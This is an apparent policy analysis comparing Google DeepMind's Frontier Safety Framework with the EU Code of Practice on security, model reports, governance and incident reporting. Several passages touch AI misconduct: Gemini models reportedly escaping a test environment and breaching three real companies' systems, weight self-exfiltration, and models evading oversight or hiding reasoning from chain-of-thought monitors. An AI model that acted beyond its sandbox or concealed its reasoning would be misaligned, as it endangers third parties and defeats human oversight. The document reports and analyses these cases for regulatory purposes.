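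| Cyber uplift | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation make higher security probably not worth its cost |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| ML R&D acceleration | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the weights alone are worth less than the systems built around them |
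| ML R&D automation | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the other CCLs |

Level 3 matches the Code's minimum and level 4 exceeds it. Whether 2+ is enough is harder to decide.

Google built 2+ on SL2 and added measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors", the two groups in the Code's minimum. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers, and a 24-hour incident response team. Some of these resemble measures in the SL3 benchmark. If Google applied them all thoroughly, 2+ might come close to SL3 in practice.

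But a system that could probably stop OC3 attackers would, by definition, be at level 3, and Google chose not to call it that. Google also describes its level 3 as level 2+ with further measures, including some to "prevent unilateral access". This addition matters because an employee who can reach the weights without anyone else's approval is the kind of insider the Code is concerned with.

Google explains the CBRN level by saying that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft "at the level of OC3 groups as defined by RAND". This seems to be a reason for choosing security below level 3. The Code doesn't allow that reasoning, because its minimum includes protection against attackers of OC3 strength, whether or not they would gain most from the model.

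The reasoning is also weak because the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal syndicate with no interest in biology could steal the weights to extort money from Google, then publish them if Google refused to pay. A small group that could never have broken into Google would then have the model. Google seems aware of this possibility, because it mentions leaks in the sentence before.

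Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might be interested in a model that reaches the cyber capability level, but it recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop them. Measure 6.1 would require Google to include these states in its Security Goal if it expects them to attack. It would be hard for Google to deny expecting this of a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, even if it says only that the model "might be of interest" to them. Google could also argue that better defences would make the harm from a theft acceptable. That would affect how much risk remains, which also matters under Commitment 6, but Google would still have to count states as expected attackers.

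Measure 6.1 is "partly covered" because Google names the right kinds of attacker for 2+ but doesn't commit to withstanding attackers as strong as the Code describes. Google could fix this by adding a one-sentence commitment to the FSF.

### Models below a critical capability level

The FSF recommends a security level only for models that have reached a CCL. The Code requires security for every model with systemic risk, from development onwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any CCL when Google released it in February 2026, so the FSF recommended no particular level for it, while the Code required Google to protect its weights against theft by a team of ten professional attackers or by a dishonest employee.

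The Code allows a company to stage its security measures as a model becomes more capable, and Google could argue that its CCLs are such stages. This argument works for an early checkpoint that can do very little, but it is less convincing for a finished flagship model. The Code allows staging of the measures but does not mention staging the minimum set of attackers that the Security Goal must cover. If the final stage began only at a CCL, a company could sell a model below that level for its whole commercial life without having to protect it against those attackers.

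Waiting for a CCL to strengthen security is also risky, because a thief who took the weights a week before the assessment would have the same model as one who took them a week after. Google's alert thresholds should give some warning, but the higher security levels can take a long time to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that expect to need the fourth security level to start work on facilities and staff vetting early. Their advice concerns research secrets, but much of it would apply to weights too.

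TCLs have no recommended security level either. For a model at the stealth and situational awareness TCL, Google only has to judge that its security is adequate. Yet a model that can evade basic oversight is the kind most likely to succeed in copying itself. Google DeepMind concedes that RAND's framework wasn't designed for the ML R&D and misalignment domain but uses it as the best reference available. The Code is more concrete, since Appendix 4.4 calls for sandboxes (isolated environments) around models. The reported escape of Gemini models from a testing environment shows why sandboxes matter, although escaping one is not the same as stealing weights.

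### Goals and concrete measures

Google DeepMind adopts the goals behind RAND's security levels but not the benchmarks. It gives a good reason, quoting RAND's point that the benchmarks are meant to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. Google runs its own data centres and makes some of its own hardware, so benchmarks written for a typical company might not suit it.

Appendix 4 also lets a signatory replace a measure with a different one that achieves the same objective, but the signatory must still address every objective. The table compares the five parts of the appendix with what the FSF mentions.

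| Part of Appendix 4 | Examples of its measures | What the FSF mentions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules for portable drives, regular updates | Identity and access management, and Google's general security framework | Partly covered |
| Unreleased weights | A register of every device that stores them, alerts when someone copies them, strong encryption, restricted data centres | Isolation of weights and better data centre security, as possible measures at level 4 | Not visible below level 4 |
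| Software with access to the weights | Access checks at least every six months, code reviews, limits on output rates | "Hardening interface-access", without details | Partly covered |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks for tampered training data | Background checks, insider risk teams, checks for tampering, and sandboxes for untrusted inputs | Partly covered |
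| Assurance | Red-teaming, bug bounties, integrity tests for staff, a team that responds to alerts | Penetration tests; advanced red-teaming and round-the-clock response as examples for 2+ | Partly covered |

Google evidently had Appendix 4 in mind. Version 3.0 of the FSF already used the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is the title of one part of the appendix. Three of the examples Google added for 2+ closely follow the measures against insiders. But Google says only that 2+ "may include" these examples, so the FSF doesn't commit Google to any of them.

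The most important gap is in tracking copies of the weights. A company that doesn't know where every copy is can't be sure it has protected them all, which is why the appendix's measures for protecting weights begin with a register of copies. RAND likewise calls keeping all copies on a few monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls, and expects it at SL2. Google may well do this, since monitoring copies is basic practice for a company that regards its weights as valuable, but the FSF doesn't show that it does.

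### Security that matches other companies'

The FSF recommends security levels but does not strictly require them. Google can also consider a model's security adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The Code has a much narrower exemption. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, because they could download a better one. An older Gemini model could qualify once someone published the weights of a more capable model, but a new flagship would qualify only if a better open model already existed.

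Suppose Google and two other companies have equally dangerous models, none of them open, and the other two companies protect theirs at level 2. Google's rule would let it do the same. Google argues that stronger security has limited value if a thief can take an equivalent model from someone else, and it warns that its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. This is partly right, because a sensible thief will choose the easiest target. But the other two models still have some protection, so the thief might fail to steal either, and a third poorly protected model would give the thief another chance.

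Suppose a determined group has a 10 percent chance of stealing each weakly protected model, and that the attempts are independent. The group has a 19 percent chance of getting at least one model if there are two, and about a 27 percent chance if there are three. If the third model is Google's, its weaker security adds about eight percentage points to the risk, even though it matches what the other developers are doing. Comparing Google's security with theirs makes sense only when an equivalent model is freely available, which is close to the Code's cutoff.

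Publishing the weights is easier to reconcile with the Code, because Commitment 6 ends once a model's parameters are public. However, the company must still find the systemic risks acceptable under Commitment 4, and it can't rely on monitoring or account bans to keep them acceptable after publication. The risks may be unacceptable even if the benefits outweigh them.

### Google's wider security

Google's actual security is probably better than the FSF's minimum. Google DeepMind says its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels. It protects its models with Google's company-wide infrastructure and the Secure AI Framework, a set of six principles that includes automated defences, threat detection and end-to-end risk assessment. Google has spent decades protecting email accounts and cloud customers, so it probably has multi-factor authentication and a team that responds to alerts.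 Its practice therefore most likely goes beyond the FSF's text in the areas covered by the general and assurance parts of Appendix 4.

That experience is weaker evidence about protecting the weights, because keeping strangers out of a network is a different task from stopping a trusted researcher who uses the weights every day. Stopping an insider depends on details such as how many people can copy the weights and who has to approve it. Heavy investment doesn't guarantee success against outsiders either. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

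The finding for Measure 6.2 is therefore "partly covered". Google has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences, since they would help an attacker. But it could name the class of attacker that its current models' security is meant to withstand, and say whether an independent reviewer agrees that it would, without revealing how the defences work.

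## What a Model Report must contain and what Google publishes

Commitment 7 of the Code requires Google to write a Safety and Security Model Report on each model. The report must describe the model, its risks and its safeguards, give Google's reasons for going ahead with the model, and explain how Google protects the weights and against whom. Google can withhold the details of its defences from the public, but it must give them to the AI Office.

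### The regulator's report and the public one

Signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office almost unredacted. Measure 10.2 also requires them to publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations, but only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. The Measure sets no deadline and does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary.

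Google also voluntarily publishes its own documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a 25-page FSF report and a model card, which is a shorter overview of the model. For Gemini 4 Argon, thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report.

One document could serve all these purposes, because the European Commission's text lets a company submit its Model Report as a public link and refer to information it has already sent. Google does not present its reports this way, however. The Gemini 3 Pro report never mentions the Code, the AI Act or the AI Office, and describes the assessment as following the FSF. "Systemic risk" appears once, where Google DeepMind considers whether outside tests had revealed deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". Elsewhere it writes about severe risk, so this sentence may come from a text written for regulators.

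None of the headings in the first three chapters of the Argon report mentions the Code either. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google says it expanded its reporting because managing these risks requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public". That reason concerns publication, so it doesn't show what Google sent to the AI Office.

### The checklist

The table compares Google's public documents with Measures 7.1 to 7.5. The Argon column relies mainly on the report's headings and on thezvi's account, so "not visible" there means these sources don't show whether Google included the item. "Absent" means the item is missing from the Gemini 3 Pro report.

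| Item required in a Model Report | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1: Design, training and abilities, and differences from other models | Partial: comparisons with Gemini 2.5; training data in the model card | Partial: data and training methods in general terms |
| 7.1: Past and expected use, including in building or testing models | Partial: intended uses in the model card; Gemini helped check the tests | Present: intended uses and a review of research automation |
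| 7.1: Versions in use and how their safeguards differ | Partial: only an earlier test version and the final one | Partial: a section on trusted access |
| 7.1: Intended behaviour, including the system prompt | Partial: rules on refusals, no system prompt | Partial: safety policies; system prompt not visible |
| 7.2: Why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins | Partial: a margin mentioned but not described | Partial: conclusions for each domain; margins not visible |
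| 7.2: Conditions that would overturn this justification | Absent | Partial: key assumptions for loss of control |
| 7.2: How the company decided, and who influenced it | Partial: internal approval, informed by outside tests | Not visible |
| 7.3: How the company identified the risks | Partial: a short summary | Partial: four domains; wider search not visible |
| 7.3: Risk modelling and assumptions about use | Partial: methods, few results | Partial: threat models and key assumptions |
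| 7.3: Risk estimates, with and without mitigations | Partial: occasional estimates, no comparison | Partial: findings for the unmitigated model, tests of safeguards |
| 7.3: Evaluation methods and results | Present, with less detail for CBRN | Present |
| 7.3: Five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Absent: only selected excerpts | Not visible |
| 7.3: Access and resources for evaluators | Absent | Not visible |
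| 7.3: Safety mitigations and their limits | Partial: few limits | Partial: several kinds of safeguard, some limits |
| 7.3: Security Goal and security measures | Partial: a list of measures, no attacker named | Not visible |
| 7.3: Plans for the next six months | Absent | Not visible |
| 7.4: Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | Absent: Google's summaries only | Not visible |
| 7.4: Why the company chose its evaluators | Partial: expertise and experience | Not visible |
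| 7.5: Changes to the risk landscape | Partial: readability of the model's reasoning | Partial: the same, and research automation |

Without the missing items, the public Gemini 3 Pro report was not a complete Model Report. Their absence does not show a breach, but if Google followed the Code in November 2025, it must have sent the AI Office more than it published. The finding for Commitment 7 is therefore "not visible".

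Measure 10.2 is "covered" for Gemini 3 Pro, since Google published high-level results for every specified risk and described its safety and security measures. For Argon it is at least "partly covered". Google published far more about Argon's risks than about Gemini 3 Pro's, but the Argon report's chapter on "Safety and Security Mitigations" has no heading on protecting the weights.

### Intended behaviour and the system prompt

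Under Measure 7.1, a company must specify how it intends the model to behave, including the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The company must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message.

Google's public documents are most specific about what the model should refuse. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind counts a response as a violation if it gives concrete help with an attack, and as acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The model may therefore analyse a known public exploit. It may also answer general questions about attacks if the questions name no target and the answers give little uplift.

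Google has also described broader principles for Argon. Punto Informatico reports that Google trained the model to respect "system boundaries", report negative results honestly and stop to ask for human confirmation. It is harder to find how Google ranks these principles against a customer's instructions. Suppose a customer tells Argon to finish a job overnight without asking questions, and the next step would cross one of those boundaries. Without knowing which instruction should take priority, the AI Office could not tell whether a model that carried on was misaligned or working as Google intended.

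The Gemini 3 Pro report does not include the system prompt. Google describes the instructions it gave the model during some tests, but customers may not get the same ones. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports that people can use Argon through the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, the Antigravity coding tool and the API, so it may have several system prompts. If those prompts differ in ways that affect safety, the AI Office would need more than one to understand the model's behaviour in all four.

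The company must also describe each version it supplies or uses, and how the versions differ in risk and safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned to give the version without cyber guardrails to its internal teams as well as to trusted defenders. A Model Report that described only the public version would therefore omit the one with the greatest potential for cyber misuse. The Argon report has a section of about two pages on trusted access, including the Fairwind programme.

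### Reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gives a brief one. It states that the model had reached no CCL and was therefore acceptable under the FSF, and that the launch was approved through Google's internal decision-making processes.

Google says it applies a safety margin when determining whether a model has reached a CCL, to allow for the limits of its threat modelling and evaluations. It does not say how large the margin is. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly.

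In the Argon summary, Google instead writes that Argon is "approaching" two CCLs. If Google chose that word deliberately, Argon is in a lower category than the designation. If not, Google should treat Argon as a model at a CCL. Google would have to state which is the case in a Model Report, since the two need very different justifications.

The company must also list the conditions that would overturn its justification. Google has no such list for Gemini 3 Pro, but some of its arguments imply such conditions. For example, a high score on the research benchmark would undermine its argument that the model was unlikely to speed up AI research much. Google also warns that the safety benefits of reading a model's thoughts could disappear if the thoughts became less legible.

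In the Argon report, Google DeepMind devotes about three pages to the key assumptions behind its loss of control assessment. Stating assumptions helps, but someone also has to check whether they still hold. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google could, for example, have decided in advance to reopen its cyber decision if an updated version completed any of the simulated whole attacks that the original had failed.

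### Random samples and selected examples

For each relevant evaluation, Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The company must also provide any record of the model's actions that materially affects the understanding of the risk. If the AI Office asks for more samples, the company must provide enough of them.

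The Gemini 3 Pro report includes six short excerpts from the model's reasoning during tests, most of them chosen to show that it was aware of its situation. It also includes one complete example of its reasoning, about whether various animals swim better than they fly. Some of the excerpts are the kind of revealing record that the Code requires alongside random samples. A random sample gives a better idea than selected examples of what a model usually does, and may expose a broken test that nobody thought to look for.

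Five samples are too few to find rare behaviour reliably. If a model deceived its user in 10 percent of test runs, five random runs would have about a 41 percent chance of including a case. At 1 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the AI Office would need 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a case. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore at least as important as the minimum of five.

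The Code also requires companies to explain how scores compare across model versions and, where applicable, with human performance. thezvi accuses Google of choosing comparisons selectively in the Argon report, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always comes out ahead. He finds this clearest for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google could answer the criticism by publishing all three models' scores on every test.

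### Safeguards and their limits

Measure 7.3 requires a company to describe its safety mitigations and their limits. The Code's example of a limit is that training on instances of bad behaviour can make later ones harder to identify.

Google discusses this kind of problem most openly for chain-of-thought monitoring. It discloses that Gemini 3 Pro's training penalised long thoughts to make the model reason efficiently. A model trained this way might leave out a step that a monitor needs to see, although Google believes its training as a whole does not encourage misleading thoughts. Google gives less detail about other safeguards. For example, it says that red teams keep testing the Gemini 3 Pro mitigations against jailbreaks, but not how often the jailbreaks succeed.

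The Gemini 3 Pro report covers security in a single paragraph, which lists measures such as physical security, endpoint security and a programme that rewards people who report vulnerabilities. Google must also give the AI Office its Security Goal, an explanation of how its measures meet that goal, and a justification for replacing any measure in Appendix 4. It must also explain how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example. Google already uses RAND's levels in the FSF, so this explanation should take little extra work.

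### The next six months

In the Model Report, the company must also describe, at a high level, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must explain how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and which new mitigations it plans for them.

Gemini 4 Carbon shows why this is useful. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced Carbon about two weeks after Argon's general release and called Carbon its strongest model yet, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Google must have been far along with Carbon when it finished its October report on Argon. If it submitted a Model Report on Argon that month, it should have told the AI Office that a model with stronger cyber capabilities might soon follow. This would have mattered because Google could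 not rule out that Argon itself was approaching the cyber CCL.

The Gemini 3 Pro report has no comparable plans for the model, though it mentions some future testing, such as laboratory trials of how much Google's models help people with physical tasks. A company has good commercial reasons not to announce its next model in a public safety report, and Measure 10.2 would let it leave such plans out of a summary. Those reasons do not apply to the full report, because the AI Office has confidentiality duties.

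### Outside reports and wider changes

Under Measure 7.4, the company must attach or link to any available reports by its independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publication, and the company need not endorse their findings. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published only its own summaries of the outside results. The public therefore cannot check those summaries against the original reports, as the AI Office could if an evaluator thought Google had softened a finding.

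Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change how companies need to manage systemic risk. The Code's examples include new scaling laws (patterns that suggest new ways to improve a model), far more efficient architectures, and better ways to train a model across many locations. Google would probably regard most of these as trade secrets. The remaining example is a chain of thought that people find harder to read, and Google publishes a good deal about readability. It checked how readable Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought was and, according to the summary reproduced by thezvi, assessed this comprehensively for Argon.

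### When the report is due

A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. This extension does not apply to the assessment that the report describes. The interim report must cover the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). For up to three weeks, the AI Office could therefore have the company's argument without most of the test results that support it.

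After that, the company has five business days to send the AI Office any update it has confirmed. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with a changelog. It can skip this regular update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
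- The model is similarly safe or safer for every identified systemic risk.

An update on Argon would be due in spring 2027. Carbon's arrival does not necessarily remove that duty, because the Code refers to a company's most capable "models" in the plural.

### What Argon's dates can show

Google announced Argon's restricted release on Wednesday 30 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Dragan and Popa's public safety post came out on Tuesday 13 October, nine business days later and the same day as the general release.

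If the restricted release placed Argon on the EU market, the 15 extra business days would have ended on 21 October. A full report delivered on 13 October would have been on time, provided Google met the conditions for a delay. If only the general release counted, the same report would have been on time without the extra days.

However, the date of a public post does not show when the AI Office received anything. Google could have sent the full report in September or still been working on it after the post appeared. No public document mentions an interim report or the AI Office's view of Google's good faith. The safety report gives only the month, so its exact publication date is uncertain.

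The two releases may also have needed different reports. According to Help Net Security, Google was still adjusting Argon's guardrails when it announced the restricted release, and was strengthening its cyber and CBRN safeguards before the general release. A report that described only the finished safeguards, as customers had them in mid-October, would be inaccurate for the first users. If the Code's deadline was 30 September, the AI Office needed a report on the version those users received, and probably an update before the general release.

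The same question arises with Carbon, which Google gave to selected cybersecurity experts in late October. By 5 November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards still had no entry for it. Perhaps Google publishes its safety documents when a model becomes widely available, as it did with Argon, and Measure 10.2 allows that. But if one of those experts was using Carbon in the EU for its own defence, the Model Report was probably due before the public had any comparable document.

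### The FSF's own disclosure clause

The FSF says much less about informing governments. If Google judges that a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public, it aims to share relevant information with the authorities where this will make frontier AI safer. The information may include model details, evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality and security. Google may also consider telling other organisations.

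The Code requires a report on every model with systemic risk, even when the results are reassuring. Under the FSF clause, Google would not tell the authorities about a model at a TCL, or about one that had passed an alert threshold but reached no CCL. It might not tell them about a model at a CCL either, if it believed its mitigations had dealt with the danger. The authorities would then hear only about the cases that worried Google, and could not check its judgment about the rest.

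"Unmitigated" is ambiguous, though. In the Argon summary, the "unmitigated model" is the model without safeguards. If the word means the same in the disclosure clause, the clause could cover a model at a CCL even when its safeguards worked well. The more natural reading is a danger that Google has not yet dealt with. On that reading, the clause should rarely apply to a model Google is about to release, because the FSF does not allow an external release until Google has found the residual risk acceptable.

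The clause could still be useful before a release. Suppose Google found during training that a model had reached the cyber CCL before adequate safeguards were in place. The Model Report might not be due for months, or ever if Google abandoned the model. The FSF clause could apply immediately, but Google only "aims" to share the information and does not name an authority or set a deadline. A firm commitment to inform the AI Office within a few days would give regulators a warning that Commitment 7 does not guarantee.

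## Responsibility, framework reviews and incident reporting

Much of the FSF depends on judgements by people inside Google, such as whether a residual risk is acceptable or a release is low-risk. Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to decide who makes and checks such judgements, and Measure 1.1 requires the Code Framework to describe the arrangement. Google describes its governance structure in three sentences of the FSF.

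### Four roles

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. Oversight means supervising the whole process. Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking their work. Assurance means telling the board, or a similar body, whether the process is adequate.

A signatory can distribute these roles among its board, executives, operational teams and auditors to suit its structure. The European Commission's text also describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. The table compares that arrangement with the FSF.

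| Role | Arrangement presumed to be sufficient | What the FSF shows | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent council | Unnamed governance bodies review the FSF | Partly covered |
| Ownership | The executives whose work may create the risk, such as the head of research or product, with managers under them | Responsibilities exist at all levels, without details | Not visible |
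| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not also run research or product, such as a chief risk officer | Legal, compliance and safety reviews, without saying who leads them | Partly covered |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside auditors as appropriate | Nothing specific | Not visible |

The arrangement gives ownership to the people whose work creates the risk, because they can change how their teams build models. They also have the most to lose from a delay, which is why the monitoring executive must not run research or product. Suppose testers want three more weeks with a model whose launch date is already public. If the head of product also ran monitoring, the testers would have to ask for more time from the person who had promised the launch. A separate chief risk officer could argue their case to the other executives, although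 the Code does not give that officer a veto.

### The "appropriate governance function"

Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", which is close to the wording of Measure 8.1. The Code requires a description of that allocation, but Google DeepMind only states that it exists.

Under the FSF, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable before a model at a CCL or TCL is released, or before high-risk internal use where that rule applies. It also decides whether a release to trusted testers can go ahead without a full assessment, and reviews material updates to safety cases. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the FSF itself. Google does not name the function or the bodies, or say whether they are the same people.

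Google was more open in version 2.0 of the FSF, which gave three examples of bodies that would review and approve its response plans: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. These councils may still have this role, but version 3.1 doesn't confirm it. frontierrisk notes that the new version refers to "Google" where earlier ones referred to "Google DeepMind", so some decisions may have moved to the wider company.

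Even if the councils still make the decisions, their names don't show whether they fit the Code's arrangement. A council can take on oversight if it is suitably independent, but one made up mostly of the executives who build and sell Gemini would be overseeing its own members.

The GovAI reviewer at frontierrisk calls the governance section "thin" and says Google doesn't explain who makes each decision, how a concern reaches more senior people, who can stop a release, or how teams settle disagreements.

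I think the criticism is right, except that the governance function can stop the release of a model at a CCL or TCL by withholding its approval. Outsiders can't tell who belongs to it, or whether a more senior executive could overrule it. The Code would not fully address the reviewer's criticism either, because a Code Framework must describe who is responsible for what, but Measure 8.1 has no rule on how to settle disagreements.

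Google could publish the title of the executive who monitors risk, and confirm that this person doesn't run research or product, without helping an attacker.

The other two Measures under Commitment 8 are "not visible". Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. Computing power is likely to be the most contested, since a large evaluation may need the same chips as the next training run. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. The Code's example indicators include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true. The FSF mentions none of these, although a company as large as Google probably has some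 of them.

### Reviewing the framework

Google's duty to review its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is much closer to the Code's equivalent. The FSF and the Code both require a review at least once a year, or sooner if something seems to have materially undermined the framework. Both reviews cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is adhering to it.

The differences are in the details:

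- **Earlier reviews.** The Code also requires one when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something *will* undermine the framework, such as a planned change in how it develops models. Google's condition covers only what has already happened.
- **Adequacy.** Under the Code, the company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models, and make them available, over the next 12 months. Google lists sources such as research, evaluation results and information from industry forums, but no period to look ahead.
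- **Adherence.** The Code requires the company to record each instance of non-adherence and the reasons for it, and to plan remedies if there is a risk of more. Google promises an assessment of its adherence without specifying what it will contain.
- **Approval.** A Code Framework must explain how the company determines that an update is confirmed, which means that it has the required approvals. Google says its governance bodies will "review" an update, but not that they must approve it.

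Google has published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework about every seven to nine months, more often than the Code's yearly assessment cycle would require. But a new version doesn't prove that anyone checked whether Google had followed the old one. The Code counts the 12 months from the date a company places a model on the market, so if the count began with Gemini 3 Pro, the assessment is due by November 2026. Google may have done one while preparing version 3.1, though it doesn't mention one in its list of changes.

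Google's list of changes also falls short of Measure 1.3, which requires a changelog that describes how and why the company updated its framework, with a version number and date. Google gives the number and date of all four versions but describes changes only for version 3.1, in six short points. It gives a clear reason for only one of them, which is that it raised security for the misuse CCLs to protect against non-state actors and insiders. The GovAI reviewer had to guess why Google merged misalignment with ML R&D, suggesting that the two risks presumably have similar threat models and need similar mitigations.

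The changelog also omits one of the most important changes, Google's removal of the higher of the two misalignment levels, which covered models that could undermine human control even when monitored. It does record that Google folded the exploratory misalignment domain into a combined one. The omission matters more because, according to frontierrisk, version 3.1 is the only version that Google published without a press release, so readers would have to compare the two versions to notice the change.

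The finding for Measure 1.3 is "partly covered". Google could fix the changelog by adding a sentence of explanation to each point and listing the levels it removed.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires a signatory to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
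|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they apply in all but exceptional circumstances. The company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It sends the report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the model and the company's response, and a root cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it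 has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years.

In the FSF, Google says it strives to learn from monitoring its models after release, including through the "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" in its risk domains. The framework doesn't define an incident, set a reporting deadline or specify who receives reports. Google may have detailed procedures elsewhere, so the finding for Commitment 9 is "not visible".

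### Gemini and the Irregular test

One case shows why the definition matters. In May 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the outside firm Irregular, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real one, and that Irregular had left internet access open by mistake.

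TechCentral.ie writes instead that Gemini bypassed the test's safeguards. Irregular's account seems more credible to me because the firm is admitting its own error. The distinction would matter in a report to the AI Office, since the root cause analysis must cover any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) treats the case mainly as a failure to manage a supplier, because the same problem at Irregular led to breaches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models. That explains the cause well, but the Code's reporting duty depends on whether the company's model was involved, so it applies even if a supplier was at fault.

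Google gave two reasons for not disclosing the incidents earlier, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It did not regard them as misalignment, because the model stopped once it identified the systems as real, and it thought they didn't warrant public disclosure, because they had caused the companies no harm. Google did tell the three companies. It also notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* describes these authorities as federal, which suggests they were American. RMF24 also quotes Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, who thinks Google disclosed the incidents too late and ruled out a more serious problem too quickly.

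The Code doesn't require companies to tell the public about incidents, so Google's silence until September did not in itself depart from it. The question under Commitment 9 is whether Google told the AI Office. Irregular says it informed the developers in late July. If the five-day deadline applied, the first report was due by 5 August, more than six weeks before Google's public confirmation. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their own incidents before going public. There is no public evidence on whether Google did the same.

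The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breach could cover the case. It includes cyberattacks, whether or not the model or its developer intended one. Entering another company's systems without permission fits the ordinary meaning of a breach. A breach still occurred even though the model stopped, but the fact that it stopped is relevant to how serious the breach was.

The best argument against reporting is that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. The Act lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. If Google is right that nobody suffered harm, the incidents may not meet that definition. But on that reading, a breach would count only if it also caused one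 of the listed harms, so the Code's five-day category for breaches would add little, which is presumably not what the drafters intended.

It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to a model under test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an open question as the Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over similar incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers OpenAI's July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Google has not named the Gemini model involved, saying only that it wasn't its latest. If the model was on the market before August 2025, the transition period could also matter.

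Given these doubts, reporting is the sensible course for a signatory. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The first report needs only facts that Google had probably gathered by the time it contacted the three companies.

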